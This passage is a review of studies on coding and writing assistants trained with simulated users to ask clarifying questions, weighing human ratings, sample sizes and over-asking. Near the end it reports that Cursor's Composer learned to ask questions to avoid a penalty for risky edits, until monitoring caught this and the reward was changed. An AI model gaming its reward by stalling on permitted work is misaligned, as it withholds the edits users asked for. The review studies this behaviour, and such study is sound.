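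Participants tried to fix GitHub issues with one of three anonymous agents: the trained one, the same model before training (Seed-OSS-36B), or GPT-5. Each session opened with a short message. The participant answered the agent's questions and made requests until they considered the task complete, then filled in a questionnaire.

### Ratings from 33 programmers

The trained agent asked at least one question in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the other agents. Participants called its number of questions "about right" in 79% of cases and often complained that the other agents asked too few. They also rated its questions more helpful.

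The trained agent's overall score was 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the untrained model and 3.79 for GPT-5. It resolved 71% of the problems, compared with 70% for the untrained model and 85% for GPT-5. Sun and colleagues conclude that training improved satisfaction mainly through better interaction, not better problem-solving. That is reasonable, but the agent had learned to respect users' preferences as well as to ask questions. Participants said it respected their preferences in 67.7% of sessions, more than for either of the other models. The study didn't include an agent trained on only some of the rewards, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the questions.

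GPT-5's score suggests that people can be just as satisfied with an agent that asks much less often, provided it solves more problems.

The similar resolution rates are harder to interpret. With simulated users and vague versions of the same 100 issues, training had raised the success rate from 29% to about 36%. With people, the agents with and without this training both did much better, and the advantage almost disappeared. The two sets of rates may not measure quite the same thing, since hidden tests determined success with simulated users. But participants could also see the full issue and the correct fix, so they could easily steer an agent that never asked a question. They had even more help than the ClarifyGPT participants who could see the tests.

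### An unclear number of sessions

According to the paper, each of the 33 participants received one task and one agent, which would mean only about 11 people per agent. But the paper also lists 300 evaluation tasks, 100 for each agent, which would require about nine sessions per person. That is plausible, because the pay of $5 per task, or about $30 an hour, implies sessions of roughly ten minutes. The paper doesn't give the group sizes, and at least some of its percentages aren't based on exactly 100 sessions, since 67.7% of 100 isn't a whole number.

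The difference affects how certain the main result is. The paper reports no statistical test for its claim that the trained agent "significantly outperforms" the untrained one. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the gap of 0.30 would be about twice its standard error with 100 independent ratings per agent, which is borderline significant. With 11 ratings per agent, chance could easily explain the gap. The 79% figure would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points with 100 ratings and 24 with 11. If each person rated several sessions, the true uncertainty is probably between these, since one person's ratings tend to be similar.

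### Questions that took more effort than expected

Questions that the simulator classified as high-effort stayed rare during training. With people, however, the trained agent asked more high-effort and more low-effort questions than the other agents. It asked questions in nearly every session, which would raise both counts, but Sun and colleagues also attribute part of the burden to the gap between simulated and real effort.

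One of their simulated sessions shows how this gap can arise. A user reported a confusing error after removing a column from time-stamped data. The agent couldn't reproduce the error, so it wrote almost 100 words explaining the problem and asking which sequence of operations had caused it. The simulator immediately supplied the exact steps, including a change to an internal setting, and the question counted as low-effort. A programmer who had run into this error at work might have to find the code again and work out which lines mattered.

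In written comments, participants praised the agent for asking clarifying questions and finding the relevant functions quickly, but complained that its questions could be too general, too numerous, repeated or in the wrong format. Sometimes it kept asking for the same details when the participant couldn't provide them. The participants had a lot of information in front of them, so a programmer at work would probably lack the requested details more often. The paper summarises these comments without saying how many people made each one.

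### Students who judged questions without answering them

Darji and Lutellier (2025), in *Curiosity by Design*, had undergraduate research assistants rate a different coding assistant. It uses a small classifier to decide whether a request is underspecified and a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 1B to write the questions. The researchers trained the question writer to imitate 9,969 examples written by GPT-4o-mini, rather than training it through conversations with a simulated user. They also collected real questions and answers from discussions on 1,000 GitHub projects, but this data was too noisy and made the model worse.

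The students had two to four years' coding experience. They first compared 100 pairs of question sets, one from the fine-tuned model and one from a standard model, and then 50 pairs of finished chats. In one chat from each pair, the new assistant had asked a question and a language model had answered it. In the other, a standard model had responded directly to the vague request. The table shows how often the students preferred the new assistant.

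| Criterion | Questions alone | Finished chats |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and focus | 68% | 82% |
| Fit with the programming task | 45% | 78% |
| Ease of rewriting the request | 53% | – |
| Useful steps or code | – | 80% |
| Correctness | – | 66% |

The students' preference for the finished chats isn't surprising, because the new assistant had more information when it wrote its code. Their preference is evidence that a reply improves the result, but a standard model given the same reply might have done as well. The comparison of questions is a fairer test of the fine-tuning. All the differences were statistically significant, although the paper describes the effects on question quality as small to medium in one passage and large in another.

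No student had to answer a question or wait for one. The assistant took an average of 133 seconds to write its questions, a delay that a programmer would notice far more than someone reading a finished chat. Its classifier was right only 73% of the time, so the assistant would sometimes question people whose requests were already clear. Darji and Lutellier consider these unnecessary questions a small burden, but they didn't measure it.

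They also suspect that real answers would have been better than the simulated ones, because a language model may not know what the person intended. That may be true of a programmer who takes the time to reply, but the students' ratings don't measure how many would reply, or how fully. In the paper's example, which resembles the caching request, the assistant asks which fields a user lookup should return and what should happen if the call fails. The user answers only the first question, and the assistant decides how to handle the failure.

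### Writers who had to keep talking

In the *CollabLLM* study (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), people answered the assistant's questions, but they were writing documents, not code. The researchers trained the assistant by continuing each conversation with a simulated user and rewarding responses that led to good results a few turns later. They also penalized responses for the amount of text the user had to read and write.

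They then asked 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each worker used the trained assistant, the untrained model, or the untrained model instructed to ask questions. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained assistant, and workers spent 10.4% less time than with the untrained model.

The comparison with the instructed model is more informative about questioning habits because both assistants asked questions. Workers finished 15.6% faster with the trained one. One person complained that the instructed model "asked me the same questions over and over". Workers also said the trained assistant asked them to repeat information, though the problem was milder. Still, training with a simulator seems to have produced better questions than telling a model to ask.

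The study's rules suited an assistant that asks many questions. Before the conversation, workers had to write answers to at least six questions about their chosen topic, so they had already thought about what they wanted. The instructions were to engage with the assistant, for example by answering its questions. Workers also had to complete at least eight exchanges, whereas a programmer who gets working code after two has no reason to continue. Ratings of the untrained model fell between the sixth and ninth exchanges, perhaps partly because there was little left to discuss.

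Wu and colleagues tested coding only with a simulated user. Their training raised the share of programming tasks solved from 9.3% to 13.0%, compared with 11.0% for the instructed model. They also gave questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous, to a version trained on these coding conversations. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. The second increase is a sign of over-asking, although no people took part in this test.

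### Developers working on their own code

No published trial appears to have given a coding agent trained with simulated users to developers working on their own projects. The participants who reviewed replays in *SWE-WhatIf* knew the work well, but simulated versions of them answered the questions. The study also didn't test how training with simulated users affects agents.

*ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest field trial. For three weeks, 17 professional developers used a coding agent on their everyday work. A second agent remembered their earlier sessions and suggested what they would probably want, such as tests for a new function. The developers marked each suggestion as acceptable, almost right or wrong. Across 209 sessions, they fully or partly accepted 86% of 174 suggestions.

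These suggestions were closer to stated assumptions than to clarifying questions, and the developers could respond without writing anything. They saw fewer than one suggestion per session on average, so they had little chance to tire of them. The researchers built the second agent by giving an existing model a memory and instructions, not by training it with simulated users. The result is encouraging for assistants that learn a person's habits and ask them to confirm a guess, but it isn't direct evidence about assistants that learn to ask questions from simulated users.

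The makers of the Cursor code editor have instead trained their coding model, Composer, on real users' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how they deploy the model in the product, collect signals from users' responses, and update it as often as every five hours. They say the user is the hardest part of the environment to simulate, and that learning from real people avoids the errors a simulator introduces.

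Composer nevertheless learned to ask too many questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question. Without a fix, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen sharply. The team noticed the problem while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

An assistant trained with real users instead of a simulator can still ask too many questions if the reward makes asking the safer choice. In separate live comparisons, the training method reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and increased the share of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28%. The company reported these figures itself, and they reflect the whole method, so they don't show how much fixing the over-asking contributed.

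### Whether programmers dislike trained questioning

There is only weak evidence that simulator training gives assistants habits programmers dislike. Some of Sun and colleagues' participants found the trained agent's questions generic, excessive or repetitive, and the assistant trained on coding conversations nearly tripled its rate of unnecessary questions about the stories. But in the three studies where people used both a simulator-trained assistant and its untrained version, they did not rate the trained one lower. The coding agent and the writing assistant scored higher than their untrained versions, and the general-purpose assistant that Suh and colleagues trained with a role-playing simulator scored about the same.

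That last result still suggests that training with a poor simulator can achieve little. When people compared the two trained assistants directly, they chose the one trained with a simulator built from real messages 57.3% of the time (margin of error 3.8 points), though they were judging whole conversations, not just the questions.

The favourable results for coding and writing also come from assistants trained with penalties for burdening the user. Sun and colleagues didn't give participants the version of their agent trained without those penalties. That version asked far more questions, and people may well have disliked it. Their study therefore supports combining simulator training with a penalty for troublesome questions, but provides little evidence about training with a cooperative simulator on task reward alone.

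Each session in the coding study used an assigned task and opened with a short message, so asking something was usually sensible, and a 98% ask rate could seem about right. In their daily work, developers also make requests that need no clarification. The agent rarely questioned complete requests from simulated users, but the study doesn't report how people reacted to the agent when they had given enough detail.

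Short sessions can't show how programmers' patience changes with use. If the agent asks the wrong number of questions in 21% of sessions, someone who uses it ten times a day will encounter the problem about twice a day. They might get annoyed and start ignoring the questions, or just as easily learn what the agent tends to ask and include the answers in their first message. Paid participants who spend ten minutes on somebody else's bug have little reason to do either.
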